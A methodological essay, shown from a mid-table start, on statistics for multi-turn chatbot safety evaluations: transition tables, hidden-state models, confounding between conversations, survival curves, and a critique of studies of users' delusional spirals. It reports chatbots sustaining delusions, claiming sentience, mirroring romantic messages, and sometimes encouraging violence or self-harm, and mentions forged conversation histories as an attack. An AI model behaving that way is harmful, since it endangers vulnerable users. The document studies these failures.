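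|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 39% | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 46% | 9% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83% | 49% | 10% | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74% | 76% | 12% | 11% |

Most of the models moved from arguing to thanking and praising each other, while Grok 4.1 hardly changed. Claude Haiku's commitments also rose from 2% to 22% of its speech acts. Across all the debates, the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%.

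Rates can shift even when the transition probabilities stay constant. In the invented example, compliance rose from 5% at turn 2 to 29% at turn 10 under a constant matrix because the conversation started far from its long-run distribution. To tell whether the probabilities themselves changed, an analyst would need separate transition tables for early and late turns. For debates scored as Ko and Geiping scored them, the analyst would first have to decide how to count a message that is, say, 60% assertive and 40% expressive.

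A shift in rates can also make messages seem to depend on the one before. Suppose 80% of a model's messages are assertive in the first half of every debate and 40% in the second, and that the order within each half is random. Over the whole debate, 67% of assertive messages are followed by another assertive one, compared with 50% of other messages (ignoring the single step between the halves). The analyst can avoid this by comparing each transition with the usual rate at the same turn number.

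### One table for each speaker

A transition table of only the model's replies omits what the user did between them. An analyst can use two tables, one for user-to-model transitions and one for model-to-user transitions, to measure separately how often a request leads to a refusal and how often a refusal leads the user to rephrase. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), a study of debates between models, similarly reports a separate matrix for each side of each pairing, such as GPT-6 Luna against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

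A transition table from an evaluation with one simulated user could be wrong for another simulated user, or for people, because a model's mix of speech acts may depend on its partner. In the debates by Ko and Geiping, the share of models' messages devoted to assertive acts was about nine percentage points lower when they debated Claude Haiku than when they debated a copy of themselves.

*Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) provides a simple example of a chain with two speakers. Its authors were building a dataset of spoken health conversations in four languages and wanted varied outlines for them. They collected 20 pilot dialogues between ten people and a chatbot, identified 11 types of act, such as presenting a health concern or offering emotional support, and estimated how often one followed another. They then sampled 1,500 outlines from the chain

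P(outline) = Π P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋₁) × P(sᵢ | uᵢ),

where uᵢ is the user's act at turn i and sᵢ is the system's response.

In this chain, the user's next act depends on the user's previous act but not on the system's reply. A user is as likely to ask about privacy after a reassuring answer as after an alarming one. This matters little in HealthDial, where the outlines only loosely guided the language model that wrote the dialogues. A simulated user with the same structure would be a poor choice for a safety evaluation, because the model's replies could not provoke or calm it. Replacing the first factor with P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁) lets the user's act depend on the system's reply, but it multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate, and 20 dialogues would not be nearly enough.

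Transition tables can also help check whether simulated users behave like people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares how often short sequences of acts occur in human conversations and in simulated ones. In each comparison, the simulator replaces one user message in a real conversation. This tests the simulator's next message after a realistic history, but not how a conversation would turn out if the simulator wrote every user message.

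### Hidden states and wrong labels

In a hidden Markov model, the observed labels depend on a state that isn't observed directly. For example, a language model might be in a guarded phase, in which 90% of its replies are refusals, or a permissive phase, in which 20% are. Because refusals occur in both phases, one refusal isn't enough to identify the phase, but a series of them makes the guarded phase nearly certain. The phases follow a Markov chain. Software estimates the chain's transition probabilities and the proportion of each label in each phase by searching for the values that make the observed sequences most probable.

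Hidden states come without names, so calling them "guarded" or "permissive" would be the analyst's interpretation. Lasting differences between conversations can also be mistaken for hidden states that rarely change. A hidden-state model is better justified when the hidden state is the true label and the observed state is a judge's imperfect reading of it, because analysts can estimate the judge's error rates by checking its labels against human ones.

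Ignoring such errors can badly distort a transition table. Suppose half of all conversations consist entirely of refusals and the other half entirely of compliance, and the judge mislabels 10% of replies at random. Two neighbouring labels will differ whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The table will therefore show a switch at 18% of steps and an average run of 5.6 turns, although no conversation switches. The chain would also predict that a model that always refuses will eventually comply in half of its replies.

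Random labelling errors create false switches, but errors that depend on neighbouring messages can create false links. A judge who has just read a declaration of love may label an ambiguous reply as romantic. A standard hidden Markov model does not correct for such errors, because it assumes each label depends only on the hidden state at that turn.

*Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (2026) uses a transition table to train a network that predicts the next act in a counselling session. The training penalises predictions that differ from the transition rates in real sessions. Unlike a hidden Markov model, the method does not have to reconstruct a whole sequence of states.

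### Lag sequential analysis

Researchers have counted transitions in human interaction since at least the 1970s, when the psychologist Gene Sackett developed lag sequential analysis. Others soon used related methods to study whether a complaint from one spouse tends to prompt a complaint from the other. In Sackett's method, the analyst picks a starting act and a target act, then compares how often the target occurs one, two or more steps after the starting act with how often it occurs overall.

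In the invented table, compliance makes up 25% of all next replies but 30% of those after a hedge. The usual test statistic is

z = (n − e)/√(e(1 − r)(1 − c)),

where n is the observed count, e is the expected count, r is the share of steps that start with a hedge, and c is the share that end in compliance. Here n = 120 and e = 100, so z is 2.6, which would be significant at the 5% level if the steps were independent. Looking two steps ahead also provides a check on the Markov assumption. A first-order chain implies that compliance will occur two turns after a hedge 34.5% of the time, so a very different observed rate would count against it.

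Education researchers have applied this tradition to chatbots. *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (2026) analyses sequences of acts when learners practise a foreign language with a chatbot. *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat* (2025) codes students' prompts, treats each conversation as one sequence, and compares the sequences of high and low achievers.

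### Romantic messages and delusions in 19 users' logs

The best-known use of this approach in AI safety is a study of people who suffered delusions while using chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages (user messages and chatbot replies) in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067.

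The researchers developed 28 codes, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each message on each code that applied to its sender. In a check of 560 labels, Gemini's labels matched the majority of three human raters 78% of the time. Half of that sample consisted of messages that Gemini had marked as positive, and the other half was drawn at random. In the random half, human raters confirmed only 19 of Gemini's 49 positive labels.

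Moore and colleagues calculated how often a code appeared at least once in the three messages after another code. They compared this with a baseline of 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the code's overall rate. They reported that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

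These figures are odds ratios, as the caption of the relevant chart states, and do not mean that the probability rose 7.4-fold. The probabilities follow from the published counts together with the number of messages from each side, which Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) report in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a companion study of the same 19 users:

| Within three messages of a user's romantic message | Baseline | Implied probability | Odds ratio | Ratio of probabilities |
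|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 52% | 89% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 56% | 83% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| User expresses a delusion | 39% | 21% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The last row probably reports an increase as a decrease. If messages alternate, only one of the three messages after a user's message comes from the user, but the baseline of 39% assumes all three do. A single user message expresses a delusion 15.3% of the time, so the implied 21% is an increase. The same mistake understates the increases in the chatbot's behaviour. With two chatbot replies instead of three, the baseline for romantic interest is 38%, and the odds ratio would be about 13.

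Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline assumes independence and is probably too high, but argue that this can only reduce the differences. This is true of increases, but a baseline that is too high can also produce an apparent decrease when the true difference is zero or positive.

#### Differences between users

A baseline that pools all users cannot separate the order of messages from differences between people. Suppose one group of users receives 32% of all chatbot replies. Two thirds of those replies are romantic, in random order, and nobody outside the group sends or receives a romantic message. The overall rate of romantic replies is then 21%, about the same as in the real data. After a user's romantic message, the chance of at least one romantic reply among the next two is

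1 − (1/3)² = 89%,

which also matches the real data. The published method would give an odds ratio of about 7.6, although the chatbots in this example never react to what the user has just written.

The real data are concentrated enough for this to matter, with one user accounting for 31% of the messages. Romantic interest appears in 21.5% of all chatbot messages, but the average of the 19 users' rates is 9.1%, so it must be much more common among some of the heaviest users. The error bars do not reflect this concentration, because the calculation treats each of the 24,678 romantic user messages as a separate trial. That would put the margin of error for the 89% at less than half a percentage point, even though the data come from only 19 users.

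Chatbots probably do respond to declarations of love, as almost any of these logs would presumably show. But the 7.4 does not measure how strongly they respond. A better baseline would come from the same conversation, for example by repeatedly shuffling each speaker's messages among that speaker's own turns. A simpler check is to count how often the chatbot was romantic in the three messages before the user's declaration. If it was romantic nearly as often before as after, the pattern mostly reflects conversations that were already romantic rather than a response to the declaration.

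#### An annotator that could see the earlier messages

When Gemini labelled a message, its input included the three messages before it. The outcome window is also three messages long, so for every reply in the window after a declaration of love, the input included the declaration. Gemini was instructed to use earlier messages only to clear up ambiguity, but context has the most influence on ambiguous messages.

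Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are affectionate but ambiguous, such as "I'm always here for you". If the annotator labels a quarter of them romantic in a neutral context and three quarters after a declaration of love, the measured rate of romantic replies triples from 5% to 15% without a change in the chatbot's behaviour. Some of that increase may be correct, because "me too" is romantic after "I love you". But the label now measures the user's message as well as the reply.

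The comparison with human raters cannot rule this out, because the raters saw the same three messages. They agreed with Gemini on 19 of 20 items for romantic interest by chatbots, but they could share its bias. A direct test would be to label a sample of replies twice, once with the real context and once with a neutral one.

#### Do romantic messages prolong conversations?

Moore and colleagues also report that conversations continue more than twice as long after romantic messages. They fitted a separate regression for each code:

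log(remaining messages) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (relative position) + error.

The relative position f is the share of the conversation already completed, so a message halfway through has f = 0.5. If the conversation has N messages in total, the number remaining is N(1 − f), and therefore

log(remaining messages) = log N + log(1 − f).

The second term is the same for two messages at the same relative position, so their remaining lengths differ only if the total lengths differ. For example, 10 messages remain at the midpoint of a 20-message conversation and 100 remain at the midpoint of a 200-message conversation, which is the same tenfold ratio as between the totals. β₁ therefore measures whether a code is more common in long conversations, apart from a small error that arises because a straight line in f only approximates log(1 − f).

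That finding is real, but it doesn't show what happens after the message. People who are attached to a chatbot may both write romantic messages and talk for longer. The abstract allows for this, noting that such topics "could promote or result from" heavy use, but the conclusion states that "relational themes promoted extremely long conversations", which the regression does not support.

Relative position is the wrong control for this question because it can't be known until the conversation ends. It matches message 10 of a short conversation with message 100 of a long one. It would be fairer to take all conversations that reached, for example, message 30 and check whether those with a romantic message by then lasted longer than the others. This still would not prove causation, because attached users might account for the difference.

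#### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Some of the most alarming results do not depend on a baseline. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence within the window in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. After suicidal messages, it discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Two researchers checked every user message in these two categories, leaving 82 violent and 69 suicidal messages.

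The chatbot's labels were not all checked in this way. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, and three of the ten it had labelled as facilitating self-harm. The labels may be more accurate directly after a violent or suicidal message, but the sample is too small to tell. Only two of the 19 users wrote at least five violent messages, and three wrote at least five suicidal ones. The logs show that dangerous replies occurred, but they cannot be used to reliably estimate how often chatbots give them.

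### Separating the directions of influence

Mehta and colleagues addressed some of these problems with a more elaborate model of delusional messages. Each delusional message adds to the log-odds that later messages will also be delusional, an effect that fades over time. The model has four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each side to its own later messages. Random effects let the strength of each pathway and each side's baseline rate vary between users.

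| Pathway | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted longer and contributed the most overall. At its average value, this influence multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by about three. Mehta and colleagues concluded that users tend to trigger delusional exchanges and chatbots tend to keep them going. Their statistical model fitted much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo delusions.

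The random effects address the main weakness of a pooled baseline by giving a user who is delusional throughout a higher baseline rate. But the labels again came from a language model that saw the three preceding messages, and the analysis treats them as free of error. The random effects also vary only between users, not between conversations. One of these users had 984 conversations, presumably some about practical matters and others about a supposed discovery in physics. Conversations about the discovery would contain many delusional chatbot replies from beginning to end, and the statistical model would attribute part of this to the chatbot's influence on itself. Adding a random effect for each conversation would show how much of that estimated influence remains.

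## Does one failure cause the next, or are some conversations simply harder?

In most data, a turn that follows a failure is more likely to fail than a turn that follows a safe reply. One possible reason is state dependence, where the failure itself raises the risk, for example because the model imitates its earlier reply. The other is heterogeneity, where some conversations are riskier throughout, for example because of their topic, and a failure is a sign that the conversation is one of them. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because deleting a bad reply from the history helps only if that reply makes later failures more likely.

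### The same pattern without any memory

Suppose half of all conversations fail at 1% of turns and the other half at 30%, and no turn has any effect on a later one. The pooled data still show a strong link between neighbouring turns:

| Chance that the next turn fails | Calm conversations | Risky conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a failure | 1% | 30% | 29% |
| After a safe turn | 1% | 30% | 13% |

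The last column differs between rows because the rows contain different mixes of conversations. Risky conversations account for 97% of all failures and 41% of safe turns. In a logistic regression on the previous label alone, the estimated odds of failure would be 2.7 times as high after a failure as after a safe turn. Cluster-robust standard errors would give a valid interval for that figure, but they would not make it a causal effect.

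Economists have long had the same problem with employment data. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, either because they lost skills while unemployed or because they were always less likely to find a job. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, illustrated the difference with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws one ball from their urn per period and puts it back, and a red ball means that the event happens. If some urns contain a larger share of red balls than others, people who drew red before will tend to draw it again, even though no draw changes the urn. Heckman called this pattern "spurious state dependence". If all urns start out the same but each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red makes a person more likely to draw it again.

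The error can be large. Heckman estimated how recent work experience affected whether married women aged 45 to 59 had a job. About 80% of them had worked in all three years of the data or in none. The coefficient on recent experience was 1.46 in a model that ignored unmeasured differences between the women, 0.273 in Heckman's preferred model, and 0.136 in the most general model. Ignoring the differences therefore overstated the effect at least fivefold.

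Figures for AI agents often have the same ambiguity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from SWE-agent, a system in which a language model edits code. GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the code may have been hard to edit. The paper also cites an analysis of methods that predict whether an agent's run will fail. Almost every comparison behind the reported accuracy was between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the methods could barely distinguish failing from successful runs of the same task, which suggests that they had mostly learned to recognise hard tasks.

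### What a random intercept with a lagged outcome can separate

The mixed-effects model with a lagged label uses u_c to represent lasting differences between conversations and γ to represent the effect of the previous label. It can separate the two because lasting differences affect how many failures a conversation has, but not their order. In a ten-turn conversation with exactly two failures, the failures can fall in 45 pairs of positions, and nine of these pairs (20%) are adjacent. If no turn affects another and the risk stays constant within each conversation, every pair is equally likely. Finding adjacent failures in well over 20% of such conversations would point to state dependence.

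Substituting the previous label for u_c does not work. Heckman tried this, and his model forecast who would work in the following three years less accurately than a model that ignored both recent experience and unmeasured differences.

Even with u_c, the model assumes that differences between conversations stay constant from turn to turn. Suppose instead that every conversation alternates between calm stretches with a 1% risk of failure and sensitive stretches with a 30% risk, with a 10% chance of switching after each turn. Failures will then follow 26% of failures and 14% of safe turns, although no failure causes another. All conversations have the same long-run failure rate, so the model attributes the whole pattern to γ and none of it to u_c. Heckman similarly found in the employment data that the unmeasured influences on a woman's work faded over time. An autoregressive term allows for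 such drift but is hard to estimate from short conversations.

### The first turn is not a neutral starting point

A lagged model usually uses the first turn to predict the second but doesn't model the first turn as an outcome. This creates the initial-conditions problem, because the model assumes that u_c is unrelated to its predictors, but the first label, which is one of them, depends on u_c. In the two-group example, 97% of the conversations that fail at turn 1 are risky, compared with 41% of the others. A model that assumes these shares are equal will attribute part of the resulting difference in later failure rates to γ, or all of it if each conversation has only two turns.

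An evaluation usually records a conversation from its beginning, so no earlier history is missing and the analyst can keep the first turn as an outcome, with its own intercept and the same u_c. Heckman's data began in the middle of the women's lives, so he had to predict their earlier work experience from variables such as their parents' education. Evaluators face a similar problem if logs start partway through a conversation or if the chatbot remembers earlier ones.

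For such cases, Heckman proposed exact and approximate solutions in *The Incidental Parameters Problem and the Problem of Initial Conditions*. The approximate solution gives the first observed outcome a separate equation linked to u_c. Wooldridge's later method lets the distribution of u_c depend on the first outcome, in practice by adding that outcome as a predictor at every later turn. Arulampalam and Stewart (2008) compared these two methods and a third by Orme in simulations. None was best in all cases, and all three mostly performed well except when there were very few time periods. A conversation of three or four turns may therefore be too short for any of them.

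### Why separate intercepts fail in short conversations

Another option is to give each conversation its own fixed intercept, which requires no assumption about how u_c is distributed or how it relates to the first turn. Heckman noted that individual intercepts avoid the bias from pooling but create another bias when the series is short.

If a ten-turn conversation has three failures in random order, the turn after a failure fails with probability 2/9, or 22%, because only two failures remain among the other nine turns. After a safe turn, all three remain, so the probability is 3/9, or 33%. This gap of 11 percentage points is the same for any number of failures, as long as the conversation has at least one failure and one safe turn. A linear regression with an intercept for each ten-turn conversation would therefore estimate that a failure lowers the risk of failure on the next turn by 11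 points, even though one turn's failure has no effect on the next. The bias shrinks to about one point in 100-turn conversations, but collecting more ten-turn conversations does not reduce it.

A comparison of certain four-turn sequences avoids both the bias and the initial-conditions problem. Write F for a failure and S for a safe turn. If the lagged logistic model is correct and the risk has no trend over the conversation, then

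P(FFSS)/P(FSFS) = e^γ.

FFSS and FSFS both start with a failure, end with a safe turn and contain two failures, so u_c cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. If a failure doubles the odds of failure on the next turn, FFSS will be twice as common as FSFS. The two are equally common in the two-group example, where one failure doesn't cause the next. But each makes up only about 2% of four-turn sequences, so the comparison needs a lot of data. Drift in the risk of failure during a conversation would still bias it.

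### Rerunning a conversation from the same history

An evaluator can replace many of these assumptions with an experiment that is impossible with people. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can produce both a failure and a safe reply from exactly the same history. The evaluator can use this as follows:

1. For each failure in the data, go back to the history just before it.
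2. Sample new replies until the judge labels one as safe.
3. Continue the conversation several times from the original failure and several times from the safe reply.
4. Compare how often the next turn fails.

The topic, the user's persona and everything said so far are the same in both versions. Call the failure rate after the new safe replies a. The gap in the pooled data then splits into two parts:

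29% − 13% = (29% − a) + (a − 13%).

The first part is the effect of the failure, and the second comes from differences that existed before it. In the two-group example, 97% of the saved histories come from risky conversations, which remain risky after a safe reply, so a is 29% and the failure has no effect. If a were 20%, the failure would account for nine of the 16 points.

If the simulated user writes a new message in each version of the conversation, the result includes the user's reaction to the failure. Reusing the same user message isolates the effect of the transcript, but the message may no longer fit the reply. Some histories may lead to failure almost every time, and these drop out of the experiment if sampling produces no safe reply. Sampling until a reply passes the judge will also favour unsafe replies that the judge misses.

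Repeated runs of the same task are a weaker version of this design. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of such runs in which the chance of an unusual tool call was 22.7 points higher right after another unusual call. They treat the runs as a natural experiment that supports a causal claim, because the model and task were held fixed. But two runs of the same task can diverge long before the first unusual call, and an earlier wrong turn could have caused both unusual calls. Restarting from an identical history would rule this out.

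### Editing the history

The other possible experiment is to rewrite the model's past replies, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-sum task. They listed 100 common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and gave the model one word per turn.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the total had changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong. If they had counted a turn as correct only when the total was right, one error would have made nearly every later answer wrong, and the scoring itself would have produced runs of failures.

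Accuracy at turn 100 differed between kinds of model, both with an error-free history and with inserted errors:

| Models | With an error-free history | As the share of errors rises |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma3, 4 to 32 billion parameters | worse than at turn 1, but better in larger models | accuracy falls |
| Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all above 200 billion | nearly perfect | accuracy falls |
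| Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering | stable | no decline, even when every past answer is wrong |

Increasing model size therefore largely solved the problem of long histories, but not of histories that contain mistakes. Sinha and colleagues even describe the effect of past errors as increasing with size. That depends partly on how one measures the effect, because a model with nearly perfect accuracy can lose more accuracy than one that already makes many mistakes.

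Unlike the reasoning models, Gemma3 models that were only prompted to think step by step still became less accurate after past errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have taught the reasoning models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the history may have weakened the influence of past turns. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Showing a model only its most recent turns also improved accuracy, but this shortens the history as well as removing errors from it.

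### Is it the error or the interruption?

A changed history may disrupt a model simply because it contains something unexpected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how strong this disruption can be. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, and for each record it wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. Without inserted text, the count was correct at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and the result was the same on a second machine. The inserted text had no clear effect on the copying and adding.

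A list of codes the model had already seen, meant to help it spot duplicates, also made it miscount in every run. Serval then compared this list with a list of irrelevant codes in the same form. Each list made the model miscount in 19 of 20 shorter runs. The error rate with the irrelevant list was 0.91 times the rate with the useful one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 2.5, so the comparison doesn't show whether the relevance of the text mattered.

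These blocks appeared only next to the current record and did not stay in the history, so they are not a direct test of edited replies. But they show why an edited conversation needs a control. To find out whether an unsafe reply causes later failures, an evaluator should compare it with an inserted safe reply of similar length and style. Comparing it with the untouched conversation would mix the effect of the unsafe content with the effect of the edit.

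Serval also added ten to the count in one of the model's own past lines. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The edited value clearly affected later ones, but the model still added one correctly at each step, so it made no new mistakes under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues. This could count as one failure or a long series of them, depending on how failure is labeled, so an evaluator should choose the label before estimating γ.

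Researchers can sometimes rule out earlier errors as an explanation without editing. Serval's model became worse at spotting duplicates late in a run. To check whether the model's own mistakes were responsible, Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind. The error rate still rose after step 200, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. Past errors cannot have caused this rise, although the number of cases is small.

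### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

An error can also make a run more likely to fail long before anyone labels a failure. Wang and colleagues model this by treating a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, for example when the agent accepts a false assumption. A contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps if recovery is impossible, and about 64% survive if r = 0.25. Wang and colleagues chose these values as an illustration and did not fit them to data.

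In this model, state dependence can be mistaken for heterogeneity. Suppose a run picks up a false assumption at step 3 and never drops it, so the risk of failure stays high from then on. If the labels record only visible failures, a regression will attribute that risk to u_c, although an earlier error caused it. The rerun experiment has the same limitation if it starts after step 3, since both versions already contain the assumption. Rerunning the whole scenario from the beginning would reveal the difference, because a hard scenario stays hard while a chance error usually does not recur.

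Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 real failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together, and trace each failure to the earliest fault that contributed to it. In 74 of the runs, the agents kept and reused the faulty information. Where the fault's position could be measured in steps, it typically entered after only 18% of the run.

These figures cannot show how much an early fault raises the risk of failure, because the sample contains no successful runs. Agents may make as many early faults in successful runs and then correct them. An estimate by Sinha and colleagues has the same limitation. They read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled the effect in their experiment.

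Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so they expected a restored agent to repeat it. They did not rerun the agents to check.

### What edited histories leave open

An edited history contains text that the model might never have written. In the running-sum task, a wrong total is at least an ordinary kind of mistake. But in a safety evaluation, a researcher might insert detailed instructions for a crime into the history of a model that nearly always refuses to give them. If the model then complies with the next request, it does so after a reply it would hardly ever produce. That result is useful for studying attackers who can forge a conversation history, but it is weak evidence of how failures follow each other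 in ordinary use.

The edit can also contradict the text around it. Sinha and colleagues had this problem with models that write out their reasoning. Changing only the final answer left correct reasoning above a wrong total, so the experiment would partly have tested how a model handles contradictions. They instead used a program to generate reasoning that led to the wrong total, but then had to decide what kind of mistake it should contain. In a conversation, the user's next message may not fit the edited reply, for example if it complains about a refusal that the edit removed.

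An effect measured at one error rate does not show how much errors matter in practice. A history in which half the replies are wrong may sharply reduce accuracy, but a model that normally makes one mistake in 100 turns will almost never have such a history. To estimate the effect in ordinary use, researchers should insert wrong replies that the model itself produced at that point in the conversation, about as often as they occur without intervention.

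## How is the time to the first failure analysed?

Survival analysis deals with the time until an event. In medicine the event is often a death. In a multi-turn evaluation it is usually the first failure, and time is counted in turns. In both fields, observation often ends before the event happens. If a conversation reaches its limit of eight turns without a failure, no failure time is observed, but survival methods still use the fact that the first eight turns passed without one.

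### Hazard, survival and censoring

Let T be the turn of a conversation's first failure. The hazard at turn t is the probability of failing at that turn among conversations that have not failed before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

The survival function is the probability that a conversation has not yet failed after turn t, or S(t) = P(T > t). To get through three turns, a conversation must get through the first, then the second, then the third, so

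S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

This is the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities. It holds however strongly the turns depend on each other, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier turns. If the hazard is the same at every turn, the product reduces to the formula pᵗ that Sinha and colleagues used.

Definitions of S(t) vary slightly. *Discrete-time Event History Analysis* (Steele and Washbrook, 2013) defines it as the probability of having no event before t, which shifts the curve by one turn.

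A conversation is censored if observation ends before any failure.

### A life table for 20 conversations

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 conversations with a limit of eight turns. Four fail at turn 2, two users leave after turn 3 without seeing a failure, three conversations fail at turn 5, and 11 reach the limit.

| Turn | At risk | First failures | Hazard | Survival after this turn | Users who then leave |
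|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

The survival column is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each turn, the analyst divides the number of failures by the number of conversations at risk, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by the previous estimate. At turn 5 that is 0.80 × 11/14 = 0.63. The two users who left count in the denominator only for turns 1 to 3. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used such curves to compare models that handle both images and text, over conversations of up to ten turns.

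Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of S(t) as S(t) times the square root of the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over all turns up to t, where d is the number of failures at each turn and n is the number of conversations at risk. The standard error after turn 8 is 0.11, so the 95% interval for survival runs from 0.41 to 0.85. The formula assumes that conversations are independent.

The average turn at which failures occurred ignores the 13 conversations without a failure, and it can get worse when the model gets better. Among the seven failed conversations, the average is (4 × 2 + 3 × 5)/7 = 3.3 turns. If a new version of the chatbot avoided the three failures at turn 5, the average would drop to 2.0.

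The mean of T over all conversations is what one would really like to know, but the data do not contain it. As *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains, it requires a survival curve that reaches zero during observation, and this one stops at 0.63. The restricted mean survival time avoids the problem by counting each conversation only up to a fixed horizon. It is the mean of T or 8, whichever is smaller, and equals the area under the survival curve:

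S(0) + S(1) + … + S(7) = 1 + 1 + 3 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.63 = 6.3 turns.

Avoiding the failures at turn 5 would raise it to 6.8. Adding S(1) to S(8) instead gives the average number of turns completed without a failure, which is 5.9. A study should therefore state which version it reports.

### Users who leave because something is going wrong

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that censoring is non-informative, meaning that conversations which end early would have had the same later risk of failure as those that continue. A turn limit fixed in advance satisfies this assumption, but users may violate it by leaving when they sense that the conversation is going badly.

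The assumption cannot make much difference here because only two users left. Survival to turn 8 would be 11/20 = 0.55 if both of their conversations would have failed by then, and 13/20 = 0.65 if neither would have. Researchers can report such bounds for any study, but the bounds widen quickly as more users leave.

Suppose half of all conversations are calm, with a hazard of 2% per turn, and half are tense, with a hazard of 20%. If every user stayed, 38% of conversations would fail by turn 5. Now suppose that after each turn without a failure, half of the users in tense conversations leave. Calm conversations then make up a growing share of those still at risk, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that fails by turn 5 drops to 26%, although the chatbot is no safer than before.

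If the evaluator has labelled which conversations are tense, they can estimate a separate curve for each group and average the two. Within each group, leaving is unrelated to risk, so the average is again 38%. If nobody recorded the tension, the evaluator cannot detect the bias from the data, because the failures that would have occurred after users left were never observed. An evaluator who uses simulated users can instruct them to stay until the limit, which is probably the simplest way to measure how long the chatbot goes without failing.

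### Endings that rule out a failure

A conversation can also end in a way that makes a later failure impossible, for example, when a chatbot refuses so firmly that the task is over. Statisticians call this kind of ending a competing event.

Suppose that at every turn, 10% of the conversations still running fail and 20% end with a refusal. After five turns, 0.7⁵ = 17% are still running. One third of the other 83% failed and two thirds ended with a refusal, so 28% of all conversations have failed. If the analyst treats refusals as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of failure by turn five is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

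The 41% estimates the share of conversations that would fail if none ended in a final refusal. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that medical researchers have read such estimates as the probability of an event in an "ideal world" where the other events do not exist. Even for that world, the estimate is correct only if the refused conversations would otherwise have failed at the same rate as the rest. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this kind of independence untestable. It is also implausible in a safety test, because a chatbot presumably refuses the most dangerous requests first.

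The 28% is the cumulative incidence, the share of all conversations that actually fail by a given turn. Its general formula is

F(t) = S*(0)h(1) + S*(1)h(2) + … + S*(t − 1)h(t),

where S*(u) is the share of conversations still running after turn u, with no event of any kind, and h is the hazard of failure alone.

Cumulative incidence can differ between chatbots that are equally likely to fail at any given turn. If a second chatbot has the same 10% hazard of failure but ends only 5% of its ongoing conversations with a refusal at each turn, 37% of its conversations fail by turn 5, compared with the first chatbot's 28%, because its conversations last longer. The cumulative incidences show how many users will see a failure, while the hazards show how the chatbots behave in conversations that are still going. Reporting the cumulative incidence of refusals as well shows how much of a chatbot's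 safety comes from ending the conversation.

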